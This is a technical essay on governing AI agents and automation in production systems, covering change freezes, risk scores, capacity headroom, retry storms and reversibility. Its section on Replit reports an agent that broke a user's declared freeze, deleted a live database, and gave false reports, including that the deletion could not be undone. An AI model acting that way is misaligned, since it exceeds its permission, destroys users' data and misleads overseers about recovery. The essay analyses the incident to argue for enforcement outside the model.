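A freeze needn't block every change if a team can tell which ones are dangerous. Meta has tried this at scale. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident, meaning one that seriously affects users. Meta sets the share of changes to hold, and the software holds those with the highest scores. A model with no skill would catch 10% of severe incidents by holding 10% of changes, so a useful model must catch more than that.

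Meta previously let a release team decide what to freeze, and later asked experts to list the risky parts of the code. The lists were crude because they applied even to changes that only edited a comment. Mockus and colleagues tested the lists against past incidents and found that they would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of severe incidents. A statistical model that scored individual changes would have caught 61% while holding back the same number of changes.

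Abreu and colleagues then compared the statistical model Meta was using with several language models. The statistical model relies on about a dozen facts about a change, including its size, its author's experience and whether its files were involved in an earlier incident. The best language model, iDiffLlama-13B, takes the change's title, test plan and code as input. Meta had trained it on past code changes and then fine-tuned it on changes labelled by whether they had caused a severe incident.

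The researchers trained the models on 855,282 changes, mostly from 2022 and early 2023, and tested them on 181,052 later changes. Of these, 1,981 of the training changes and 305 of the test changes had caused severe incidents.

| Share of changes held | When Meta holds this share | Severe incidents caught by the statistical model | Severe incidents caught by iDiffLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weekends | 18.7% | 26.2% |
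| 10% | Periods of medium impact on users | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | Periods of high impact, such as Black Friday | 84.6% | 88.5% |

At the 5% level, iDiffLlama-13B held about 9,050 changes to catch 80 that caused incidents, so more than 99% of the held changes were harmless. At the 50% level, about 35 of the 305 bad changes got through, or about one in 2,600 released changes, compared with about one in 600 when nothing was held. The language model has a clear advantage when Meta holds few changes but only a small one when it holds half. The model performed similarly on code from another part of Meta.

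"Caught" here means that, based on historical data, the model would have held the change, not that anyone would have found the fault. A developer whose change is held on a Friday can release it on Monday with the fault still in it, although engineers would then be at work to deal with it.

Results from live use are encouraging but less rigorous. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, Meta held 26% of changes, let about a third of those through after the people who wrote them gave a reason, and had no major incidents. In the following winter's freezes it held 16%. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta released 42% more changes that winter than the winter before and had 52% fewer severe incidents. Severe incidents per change therefore fell by about two thirds. But there was no control group, and Meta may have improved its testing or changed different code that year. Most of the researchers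 work for Meta, and they were evaluating their own tool.

*The state of the research* (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, Meta released more than 10,000 changes that an ordinary freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't give the number of incidents that followed. At the average rate in the 2023 test data, 10,000 changes would cause about 17 severe incidents. At the rate for changes that passed the 50% level, they would cause about four. Without the actual number, readers can't tell how well the score worked.

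Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, is considering something similar for live events, during which its freezes block every change. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a change is risky from the change alone. On data from 2024, 93% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it flagged 79% of all the risky ones. They conclude that it could shorten freezes "without compromising safety". That seems too strong, because the model missed about a fifth of the risky changes and a full freeze would have blocked them all. Kurup and colleagues have yet to run it alongside real releases during a live event.

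Risk scores may work less well for changes made by agents. Meta's models were trained on code that people wrote in 2022 and 2023, and the statistical model counts an author's previous changes as experience, so an agent that had submitted thousands of changes would count as highly experienced, whatever the quality of those changes. The scores also cover code, whereas agents in operations more often change settings, restart services or delete resources. Meta is building models for configuration changes but says that work is less advanced. Few companies have nearly 2,000 labelled incidents to train on, so most should start with a freeze that holds all of an agent's changes.

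### Replit's agent and the freeze that existed only in a chat

In July 2025 a change freeze failed because it was only a request to the agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform for "vibe coding", in which users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he was still praising Replit on 17 July. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false reports, and then that it had deleted his database.

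Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. According to Nolan's report in Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing and had run commands without authorisation. As with PocketOS, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

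SaaStr's own account is more useful because it describes how the system was set up. The development and live versions of the application shared a database, so the agent could delete live data while doing development work. Lemkin hadn't realised the database was shared. SaaStr also says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin could only type instructions, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes him on the eleven warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so some of them may have been about that rather than the freeze.

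The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his. Both claims were false. Lemkin tried the rollback and announced on X that it had worked, though Nolan writes that he recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may have produced a plausible answer without any information on the question, in which case "lying" is the wrong word. Either way, a user who believed the agent would have given up on recovering the data. Lemkin later told Nolan that he should have challenged the claim. After an accident, people should get information about recovery from the provider or its documentation, not from the agent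 that caused it.

On 20 July, Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze. He posted that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps, and seconds later the agent broke the new freeze too.

Instructions aren't enough to enforce a change freeze, even if an agent nearly always follows them. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of respecting the freeze at each action, the chance that it breaks the freeze at least once in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A person under the same instruction would make far fewer changes and would probably remember the freeze from one hour to the next. A freeze for agents therefore has to work outside the model, by removing their ability to make changes.

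Replit's response mostly did this. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Replit had begun giving applications separate development and production databases that weekend, and the feature arrived the next day, according to Tessl, which makes AI coding tools. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything, which Replit released as Plan mode on 5 September (Replit, 2025).

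According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database, but it can read live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the application, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Replit also saves the database's contents in each checkpoint that users can return to.

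Replit took longer to fix an older weakness, which let a copied application keep using the original's database. It shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's accident.

SaaStr believes the separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that Plan mode amounts to a freeze. Plan mode lasts only until the user turns it off, whereas a freeze should hold for everyone until a set date. If an agent has no reason to write to production, though, removing its write access is better than any freeze because it protects live data all year.

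### Hard cases for an agent

A job might outlast its maintenance window, so an agent should start one only if there is time for the slowest expected run and for undoing it. Suppose a shop's window runs from 02:00 to 04:00 and an agent wants to restructure a large table. The job should take 60 minutes, but the slowest rehearsal took 90, and undoing it takes 40. The agent needs 90 + 40 = 130 minutes in the worst case, so it shouldn't start even at 02:00, although the job is expected to take only half the window. If the window ended at 04:30, the agent could start as late as 02:20. If the job is still running 40 minutes before the window closes, the agent should undo it or stop at a safe point.

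Safe stopping points make this much easier. GitLab asks engineers to build them into long operations that block other releases. An agent could restructure the table in ten parts, leaving the database in working order after each one, and continue the next night. Software that kills the job at 04:00 might leave the table half converted, which could be worse than running late. Before the job starts, the policy check should therefore compare its worst-case duration with the time left in the window, and only a person should be able to extend the window.

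GitLab states all scheduled times in UTC, which avoids misunderstandings between colleagues in different countries. Local times also cause errors when the clocks change. In Berlin, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 is skipped on one Sunday in March and repeated on one in October. A language model has no clock and learns the time only if other software supplies it, so the policy check should read the clock itself instead of relying on the agent to report the time.

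A window written in UTC still has to be set around particular time zones. Traffic depends on users' time zones, and how quickly someone responds depends on engineers' time zones. A company with customers in London and Sydney may have no quiet night. GitLab's weekend lock runs from 17:00 on Friday in California to 09:00 on Monday in New Zealand, both in standard time, so it roughly covers the hours when offices everywhere are closed for the weekend. A company with a single office would need a longer lock.

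Actions that an agent queued before a freeze should not run during it. For example, an agent may get approval on Thursday for a change scheduled for Saturday, or schedule a feature to turn on at midnight. Meta requires engineers to finish releases that are already under way before a freeze begins. The policy check needs to run when a scheduled action takes effect, as well as when the agent submits it.

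Software doesn't necessarily enforce a freeze by default. GitLab's *Set a deploy freeze in the UI* describes a design in which a team's release jobs still run during a freeze until somebody edits their configuration to prevent it. After that, a release that falls inside the freeze is skipped, and someone has to restart it by hand afterwards. Restarting by hand is inconvenient for people but a good rule for agents. If 50 held actions all ran the minute a freeze ended, they would recreate the large release described above. Some would also be out of date, such as a restart for a fault that someone had already repaired. When the freeze ends, any earlier approval should have expired, and the agent should examine the system again and make new proposals.

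Reading during a freeze is generally fine, because a freeze restricts changes. GitLab recommends that engineers investigating live systems normally limit themselves to read-only operations. An agent can use the time to diagnose faults, do dry runs, look for certificates about to expire and prepare changes for later. It should use read-only credentials, because a command's name is a poor guide to what it does. The Prisma command that emptied a live database in July 2026 was meant to compare two schemas. Heavy queries can also slow a busy service, so an agent should read from a separate copy of the data if there is one.

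## Peak load and spare capacity

Maintenance windows and freezes are based on how busy a system is expected to be at a given time, but the risk depends on the actual load, which can make a routine action dangerous within a few hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which is one of several sites that serve the same users behind a load balancer. When a cell is faulty or needs maintenance, an engineer or an agent drains it by taking it out of the load balancer, so the other cells receive its requests. Google rates this action as low-risk in normal conditions and possibly high-risk during a regional peak.

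Changes are riskier at peak load because the system has less spare capacity to absorb a loss and each minute of failure affects more users. Recovery also takes longer, partly because users and programs retry failed requests, which adds load to the failing system.

### The headroom calculation

Suppose a service has five cells that can each carry 100 units of load.

| Total load | Load per cell with five cells | After one drain | After two drains |
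|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| 400 | 80 | 100 | 133 |
| 425 | 85 | 106 | 142 |

At a total load of 300, draining one of five cells leaves the other four carrying 75 each, which they can easily handle. At 425, the same command raises their load to about 106 each and overloads the service.

Headroom is the capacity a system would have left at its current load if it lost one of its parts. Without one cell, the service would have 400 units of capacity, so its headroom is 100 at a load of 300 and minus 25 at a load of 425. At 425, a single power failure would overload the service even if no agent did anything.

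Draining a cell at 300 uses up all the headroom. If a second agent then drains another cell, or one fails, the remaining three run at exactly 100, and any small rise in traffic overloads them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its 2016 book, covers this case with two spare clusters. If each cluster can handle 5,000 requests a second and the peak is 19,000, four clusters carry the load and the service needs about six, so that one can be out for maintenance while another fails.

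The figures in the table are correct only if the load balancer spreads requests evenly. Many load balancers send requests to the nearest site instead. If all 60 units from a drained cell go to one neighbour, that neighbour's load rises to 120 and it overloads, although the average is only 75. The check before a drain should therefore predict the load on each cell.

Capacity figures need to be backed by load tests. Google recommends testing each component until it breaks, because engineers find it hard to predict which resource will run out first. Its search engineers test clusters beyond their rated capacity, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. A test result goes out of date when new software uses more resources per request, so an agent that relies on last year's figure may overestimate spare capacity.

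Some actions reduce capacity without appearing to. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000. Suppose an agent restarts the cache and its contents are lost. At night, with 250 requests a second, the database can answer them all until the cache refills. At 2,000 requests a second, it receives almost seven times what it can handle. A policy check that always classes a cache restart as harmless would therefore be wrong at the higher load.

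### The signals in Google's risk check

Each of the four signals in the risk check that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe bears on the drain:

- **Ongoing deployments.** Servers that are restarting with new software can't serve requests. If a release takes 10% of each cell's servers out of use, a cell can carry 90 units instead of 100. At a load of 370, a drain would leave 92.5 per cell, which is safe without the release and unsafe with it.
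- **Error budget status.** A service that has already failed its users this month can afford less risk.
- **Active incidents.** Another cell may already be failing, or engineers may be moving traffic towards the cell that the agent wants to drain.
- **Time of day.** The hour gives a rough forecast of load and of how many engineers are awake.

Google also labels past incidents with risk categories, which its agents can use before applying a fix, according to a post by Malesevic and Heiser introducing their paper. Before a drain, ordinary software also checks that enough capacity is available, whoever requested the drain. If the risk score is high, the software sends the request to a person for approval. The paper doesn't give the thresholds, the weight of each signal or the number of requests the check has stopped, so other companies can copy the list but will have to set their own limits.

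Time of day is the weakest of the four signals. A news event can cause a peak at three in the morning, and when one region fails, its traffic can move to another where load is normally low at that hour. A team that can measure load should use the measurement instead of the time of day.

The time of day is still useful for forecasting load. Suppose an agent wants to drain a cell at 16:00, when the load is 300, for maintenance that takes three hours. By 19:00 the load will be 425. A check based only on the current load would approve the drain, and the service would overload that evening. The check should use the highest load expected before the cell is back at full capacity. That can be some time after the maintenance ends, because a returning cell may have an empty cache, and Google advises adding traffic to such a cell slowly.

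### Several agents at once

Two agents can each calculate correctly and still overload the service together. Both read a load of 300 and five working cells, conclude that the remaining four cells will run at 75 each, and drain a cell. This can happen when the check and the drain are separate steps, because the second agent can pass the check before the first drain shows up in the measurements.

Teams can use a shared record of capacity to prevent simultaneous drains from removing too much. An agent reserves the capacity it plans to remove, and the policy check subtracts all existing reservations before the drain begins. The record also has to include servers that are restarting for a release and drains started by people. Google checks for concurrent actions and enforces global rate limits on drains.

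A rate limit isn't enough by itself, because an agent limited to one drain an hour could empty all five cells in five hours if nobody returned them to service. Agents also need a limit on how much capacity they may have out of service at once, such as one cell in this example. This limit should apply to all agents together, since a limit of one cell each would let five agents drain all five cells.

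### Retries and slow recovery

An agent that drains a cell and sees errors rise can return it to service. This generally works at low load, but at high load the service may stay down.

Programs usually repeat a request that fails or gets no answer in time. Google's chapter describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are sent again a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so it rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Repeats at several layers multiply. If a web page, the server behind it and the layer below each make four attempts, one click can cause 64 requests to the database.

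*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, from programs that repeat any request left unanswered for four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the queue kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. If the server takes requests in order, the tipping point is a queue of about 4 × 35 = 140. Beyond that, every new request waits more than four steps and is sent at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more requests per step.

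In the five-cell service at a load of 425, the agent might restore the fifth cell within minutes and bring capacity back to 500, but if each request now arrives twice, the load is 850 and still exceeds capacity. Google gives a more severe example, in which servers crash under overload. A service that began to fail at 11,000 requests a second might have only 10% of its servers healthy at any moment, and engineers would have to cut the load to about 1,000 requests a second before it could recover.

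A metastable failure is one that continues after its cause has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. Huang and colleagues studied 22 of them at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of them going, and in over 55% of cases engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common. The sample comes mostly from public incident reports, which companies tend to write for severe outages, so the typical metastable failure may be shorter.

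The length of the outage matters more than the traffic. Suppose a drain at the online shop has a 1% chance of making every request fail. At night, with 1,000 requests a minute and a cell that can be restored in five minutes, the expected harm is 50 failed requests. At peak, with 10,000 requests a minute, the expected harm would be 500 failed requests if the repair still took five minutes, but 24,000 if retries kept the shop down for four hours. The higher traffic multiplies the expected harm by 10, and the slower recovery multiplies it by another 48. An agent's ability to undo its action quickly is therefore a good reason to let it act at low load but a poor one at peak.

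Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom. In their simulation, the server wastes capacity repeating requests it has already answered, and the failure can disappear if the server handles original requests first. They also describe a gaming platform where the failure caused the number of active servers to keep oscillating, without the usual signs of overload. Better retry rules would make drains safer at any hour, but a team that hasn't tested its retry rules should assume that a peak-time overload will continue after its cause is gone.

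### Google's network outage of June 2019

The two outages below involved ordinary automation, with no language model. In both, the software did a kind of work its owners had authorised.

On Sunday 2 June 2019, parts of Google's network in the United States became congested for up to four hours and 25 minutes, which disrupted YouTube, G Suite and many cloud customers. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to software that automates maintenance in data centres. The software was allowed to stop jobs on machines due for maintenance and restart them afterwards. The jobs that control the network had been wrongly marked as ones the software could stop.

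The software didn't check that all the jobs it was stopping were at the site under maintenance. Because of a bug, maintenance at one site stopped network control jobs at several others. Google ran several copies of this control system so that one could fail without harm, but the software stopped them together.

The network kept working for a few minutes without its control system, as Google had designed it to, and then lost much of its capacity. Automation that checked for errors immediately after acting would have found none.

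Load then slowed the repair. Google's engineers knew of the failure within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete with users' traffic on the congested network. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities kept for such emergencies. The engineers found the cause and halted the automation after 76 minutes, but the stopped jobs had lost their configuration, so they had to rebuild it. Capacity began to return more than two hours after the halt.

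The outage began late on a Sunday morning in California, so a rule that moved maintenance to weekends would not have prevented it. Google decided instead to make its cluster software reject requests to stop jobs in several locations at once, a limit that works whether the request comes from an agent, a script or a tired engineer.

### AWS's scaling action of December 2021

On 7 December 2021, automation at AWS added capacity to one of its services, as it was allowed to do. According to AWS (2021), this set off unexpected behaviour in a large number of programs on its internal network. The programs opened so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices linking the internal network to the main one. The resulting delays led to more connection attempts and retries, which kept the network congested. The programs were supposed to wait longer between attempts when the network was busy, but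 a hidden fault prevented this.

AWS names no check that the automation should have made. The relevant condition was whether the linking devices could handle the connections that the scaling would cause. Checking their spare capacity beforehand might not have helped, because nobody expected the surge. Scaling in small steps, with a rule to stop if connections rose, would have been more likely to help, provided that the surge grew with the size of the step.

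The congestion also cut off the operators' live monitoring data and impaired the systems they use to release fixes. The operators worked from logs and made changes cautiously because many customers' applications were still running. The network devices recovered after almost seven hours. Some services took longer because they had a backlog to clear, and at 18:40, about 11 hours after the start, one was still delivering events late.

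Agents that scale a service up need a limit on how much capacity they can add in one step. The automation in this outage was adding capacity, so a limit on how much agents may remove would not have prevented it.

In both outages, the overload also damaged the tools for monitoring and repairing it. An agent that diagnoses faults through the same network would lose its measurements just when it needed to undo its change. If the load data is missing or several minutes old, the policy check should treat headroom as zero. Before a risky change, the team should make sure the rollback works over a separate connection.

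### Whether agents should act only off-peak

The simplest way to reduce the risk from high load is to let agents change production only at quiet times. Fewer users are affected then, there is more spare capacity, and a failed change is less likely to start a retry storm. Google suggests releasing updates off-peak if a team hasn't set aside spare capacity for them.

The main objection to making changes at night is that some faults appear only under load. On 13 June 2023, AWS's Lambda service, which runs customers' code on demand, added servers during an ordinary morning rise in traffic. According to AWS's report, at 11:49 one section of the service passed a size no section had reached before, which exposed a hidden software defect. Customers' requests failed for almost two hours. A change made at night would not have revealed this defect unless AWS had also recreated the daytime size.

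An off-peak rule can worsen a fault like the one in the shop's connection edit. The edit raises each server's connection limit, so the 40 servers can together request more than the 1,000 connections the database allows. Suppose each server needs only five connections at night. An agent tries the edit on four servers, finds nothing wrong and continues to all 40, which use 200 connections in total. By midday each server needs 45, or 1,800 in total, and the whole shop fails at once. If the agent had made the edit at midday, the database would have started refusing connections when only a few servers had the new limit.

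A change made at a quiet time can also cause a failure hours later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes a small addition of servers to a data-streaming service between 02:44 and 03:47. Each server ran a thread for every other server in the group, so the addition pushed every server over the operating system's thread limit. The first alarms came at 05:15. Engineers had to restart many thousands of servers, but could restart only a few hundred an hour because starting servers use the same resources as users' requests. The service returned to normal at 22:23.

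In October 2025, a hidden defect in automated management of DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, started an AWS outage (InfoQ, 2025). The outage lasted from 23:48 on a Sunday until 14:20 on Monday, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). It began when few American customers were at work and continued through their Monday morning.

The two sides of the argument mostly concern different actions. Draining a cell or restarting a cache removes capacity and risks overload, so an agent should do it when the measured headroom is large. Editing a setting or releasing code changes how the system behaves, and the risks include faults that appear only under load. An agent should begin such a change on a small group of servers at a quiet time, leave it there through the next peak, and then continue. This would delay the shop's change by a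 day, but the peak would test four servers instead of 40. At 45 connections each, those four would use 180, and the other 36 would use at most 720 under their old limit.

Even this can miss a fault that depends on the total number of connections. With 900 in use, the four servers would look healthy, as they did in the original canary release. To find the fault, the team would have to extend the change in stages, with a busy period after each, or load-test all 40 servers. Google warns that artificial traffic may not expose the same limits as real traffic.

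An off-peak rule also prevents an agent from helping when faults do the most harm. Suppose one of the five cells starts failing every request at a load of 425. If nobody acts, 20% of requests fail. Draining the cell would send 106 units to each of the others and overload them. But if the load balancer first refuses 45 units of traffic, draining the cell puts only 95 on each of the others, and about 11% of requests fail. A ban on all peak-time changes would block this action, so a rule based on predicted load per cell is better. Software should enforce the order of the two steps, because draining first would overload the other cells.

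### The error budget as a further condition

A service's spare capacity shows whether it can handle a change now, and its error budget is how much more failure the team will accept this month.

If the team counts failed requests instead of minutes, an outage at peak uses more of the budget than an equally long one at night. Suppose the shop averages 4,000 requests a minute, or about 173 million in 30 days. A 99.9% target allows about 173,000 of them to fail. A complete outage would use that up in 17 minutes at peak and in almost three hours at night.

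A team can turn this into a rule by comparing a change's plausible worst case with the remaining budget. A ten-minute outage at peak would cause 100,000 requests to fail, using 58% of the month's budget. If the shop has already used half, an agent shouldn't make an optional change with that risk at peak, but could make it at night, when a ten-minute outage would cause 10,000 failures.

A full error budget doesn't make up for a lack of spare capacity. If a drain at peak load starts a four-hour retry storm, 2.4 million requests fail, about 14 times the monthly error budget. The policy check should therefore require enough spare capacity first, then use the error budget to decide among the changes that pass.

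When the error budget runs out, agents should lose permission for optional changes, such as upgrades and cost savings, but keep permission for tested repairs that pass the headroom check. If a faulty cell is failing 20% of requests, for example, leaving it in service causes more failures than safely draining it.

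## Reversible and irreversible actions

Rules about environment, time and load can't settle what an agent may do unless they also cover the kind of action. For example, an agent at the online shop could restart a web server and delete a table of old orders on the same quiet night, with plenty of spare capacity and most of the month's error budget left. The environment, hour and load would be the same for both actions, but a mistaken restart would leave the shop one server short for a minute, while a mistaken deletion might permanently lose the orders.

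### Four kinds of action

Agents do four kinds of things to a running system:

- They read logs, measurements and settings.
- They propose changes for a person to make or approve.
- They change things that somebody can put back, such as a setting.
- They destroy things that nobody can put back.

A command's name often doesn't show whether its effects can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, catalogued 536 tools that agents can call. They warn that a database query starting with SELECT, the usual word for reading, can still change data through the functions it calls. A command's arguments matter too. Reducing a service from 40 servers to 30 is routine, but using the same command to reduce it to zero causes an outage.

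Irreversible actions seem rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would interrupt an agent about once every 125 calls. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the share in operations work could be quite different.

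### What counts as reversible

Researchers usually define reversibility by whether an inverse exists. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action is reversible if another action exactly cancels it. Classical planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), accepts any sequence of actions that restores the earlier state. An operations team needs a stricter definition, because a sequence that nobody has tried, or that takes two days, is little use in an outage. An action is reversible only if there is a way back that:

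1. the team has tested,
2. works within a stated time, and
3. does not depend on anything the action destroys.

Undo procedures need testing because even documented ones can fail in particular circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tried the standard way of undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) in git. It worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two versions, git restored the files without keeping its record that a merge had been in progress. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. This is a good habit, but each new script is untested until someone runs it.

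The time limit for recovery should depend on how much harm the failure does. A six-hour restore is fine for an internal report that managers read on Mondays but far too slow for a checkout at peak times. The ability to undo a change can also expire. Railway keeps daily database backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, so a customer who relies on these can't recover from a mistake that goes unnoticed for four months.

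Meeting the third condition usually requires preparing a way to undo the action before it runs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software for agents that work on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Before each write, the software records how to reverse it, for example by saving the old configuration before applying a new one.

Some actions can be compensated for but not undone. If an agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the money, but the customer will still have been without it for a few days. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should ask before taking such actions or stay within a budget approved in advance.

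### Five actions

| Action | Way back | What can go wrong with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one web server | The server starts again | It kept something only in memory | Usually reversible |
| Reduce 40 servers to 30 | Add ten servers | They arrive too late at peak | Reversible if there is headroom |
| Drop a database column | Add the column again | The new column is empty | Irreversible without a separate copy |
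| Delete a volume and its backups | None | The backups are gone too | Irreversible |
| Send an email | None | People have read it | Irreversible |

Nobody can reverse a server restart, but the server normally returns to its previous state. However, a server that holds customers' shopping baskets in memory will lose them, and if somebody edited a server's configuration file weeks ago and forgot about it, the restart will put that edit into effect. Repeated restarts can also do harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an agent that makes an incident worse because it keeps restarting a service when the real problem is a database the service depends on.

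Whether a command is reversible can depend on traffic. Suppose an agent cuts an online shop from 40 servers to 30, and each server can handle 300 requests a minute. The remaining servers can handle 9,000, which is ample at night, when 1,000 arrive. At peak, 10,000 arrive and the shop overloads. Adding the ten servers back takes a few minutes in both cases, but at peak, retried requests may keep the shop down long after the servers return.

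Tools that manage schema changes often generate a second migration to reverse the first. If the first drops a column, the second creates an empty column with the same name but can't restore the values. A safer method is to stop the software from using the column, wait a few weeks, copy the values elsewhere and then drop the column. Madden mentions an agent that responded to a schema warning by dropping 87 tables, and he blames the tools more than the agents. Prisma 8 verifies every step of a migration, which should catch one that doesn't run as planned, but probably not one that correctly removes data somebody still needs.

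Deleting the volume at PocketOS also deleted the customer's own backups. The same happened to Alexey Grigorev, who writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that AWS's support staff restored his database in about 24 hours, after he had paid for a higher level of support. The deletion was still irreversible by the definition above, because Grigorev had no tested way to restore the data himself and depended on AWS having one.

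Whether a database deletion is reversible also depends on the options in the deletion command. According to AWS's documentation, deleting a database instance also deletes its automated backups, but not snapshots (saved copies of the database) that someone took manually. Customers can ask AWS to retain the automated backups or take a final snapshot. With a final snapshot and a tested restore, the deletion can be reversible. But AWS can't take the final snapshot unless the database is in its normal "available" state, and agents are likely to be cleaning up broken databases.

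If a shop's agent wrongly emails 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, the shop can send a correction, but some customers will already have bought elsewhere. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state for a rollback before any destructive action, but notes that this may not help with sent emails and published messages. The shop could hold the agent's outgoing mail for ten minutes so that it could cancel an email before it was sent.

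Emails can also make an otherwise reversible change irreversible. An agent that wrongly marks 200 orders as shipped can correct the database in seconds, but the shop's software may already have emailed 200 customers. Waghmare and Sufi rate such a change by the database edit alone and acknowledge that other reviewers might rate it higher. The higher rating is safer for deciding how much authority to give an agent.

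### Crossing the action with the environment

Podala Narasimha's framework for agents on Kubernetes crosses four kinds of action with three environments:

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (pull request, dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
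| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

A pull request is a proposed edit to shared files that takes effect when someone merges it. "Notify" means the agent acts and tells a person. "Denied" means Kubernetes rejects the request, so an agent has to open a pull request to delete something in production.

The table is a proposal by Podala Narasimha, an independent author, who reports no measurements of how well it works. It sensibly gives agents less authority in environments closer to customers and for actions that are harder to undo. Requiring approval for deletions even in development is stricter than many teams will accept, and seems unnecessary where a script can rebuild the environment in minutes.

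A more serious problem is that the table separates deletions from other changes by the type of command. Dropping a column is technically a change to a database table, and overwriting a file is not a deletion, yet both destroy data. A team using the table should use the bottom row for any action it has no tested way to undo, whatever the command is called.

### Adding time and load

Podala Narasimha's table leaves out the time of day and the load. The grid below adds them for three actions at the online shop. It is an untested worked example, not a published standard, and it assumes that staging is properly isolated and that the freeze is hard and covers production.

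| Action | Staging | Production, off-peak | Production, peak | Production, change freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one web server | **Allow.** No customers use it, and the server is back in a minute. | **Allow and notify.** The other 39 servers can easily carry the load. | **Allow if the other servers have room, otherwise ask.** A restart removes capacity. | **Ask, unless the freeze permits restarts.** Few engineers are at work. |
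| Raise the connection limit | **Allow and notify.** The old number is easy to restore, but colleagues may be testing there. | **Ask until automatic rollback has worked for this kind of edit, then allow on four servers.** Some faults appear only under load. | **Ask.** A retry storm can continue after the rollback. | **Refuse.** The edit can wait. |
| Delete old customer records | **Ask, unless a script can rebuild the data.** It may be the only copy. | **Refuse, but let the agent propose it.** A quiet hour doesn't make lost records easier to recover. | **Refuse.** The loss is the same, and a large deletion can slow the database. | **Refuse.** The clean-up can wait, and a mistake may go unnoticed for days. |

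The risk of the restart depends mostly on load, and the risk of the configuration change depends on load and on who is at work. The risk of the deletion hardly depends on either, because the same data is lost whenever it happens, so moving it to three in the morning looks careful but doesn't make it much safer.

A disk that is filling up usually doesn't justify letting the agent delete old records at peak. The shop would stop if the database ran out of space, but the agent can usually add disk space instead, which destroys nothing.

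A grid that rates one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. AWS keeps a deleted database's retained backups for the retention period in effect at deletion. Suppose an agent shortens that period from 30 days to one on Monday to save money, which looks like an ordinary configuration change. On Tuesday it gets approval to delete the database from someone who assumes the backups will last 30 days. A policy check should therefore treat an action as destructive if it shortens the recovery period or removes a means of recovery. Examples include deleting a snapshot and turning off backups.

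### Undoing a change after others have followed

A change that is easy to undo at first can be hard to undo a day later, because other people have built on it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" in software releases. When dozens of changes have followed the faulty one, returning to the last good version also removes the bug fixes and security patches made since.

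Suppose the shop's team releases ten changes a day and discovers after two days that the first was faulty. A full rollback removes 20 changes, 19 of which were fine. If 5% of changes repair something important, the chance that the rollback removes at least one such repair is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. If agents quadruple the number of changes, the rollback removes 79 good ones, and the chance rises to 98%.

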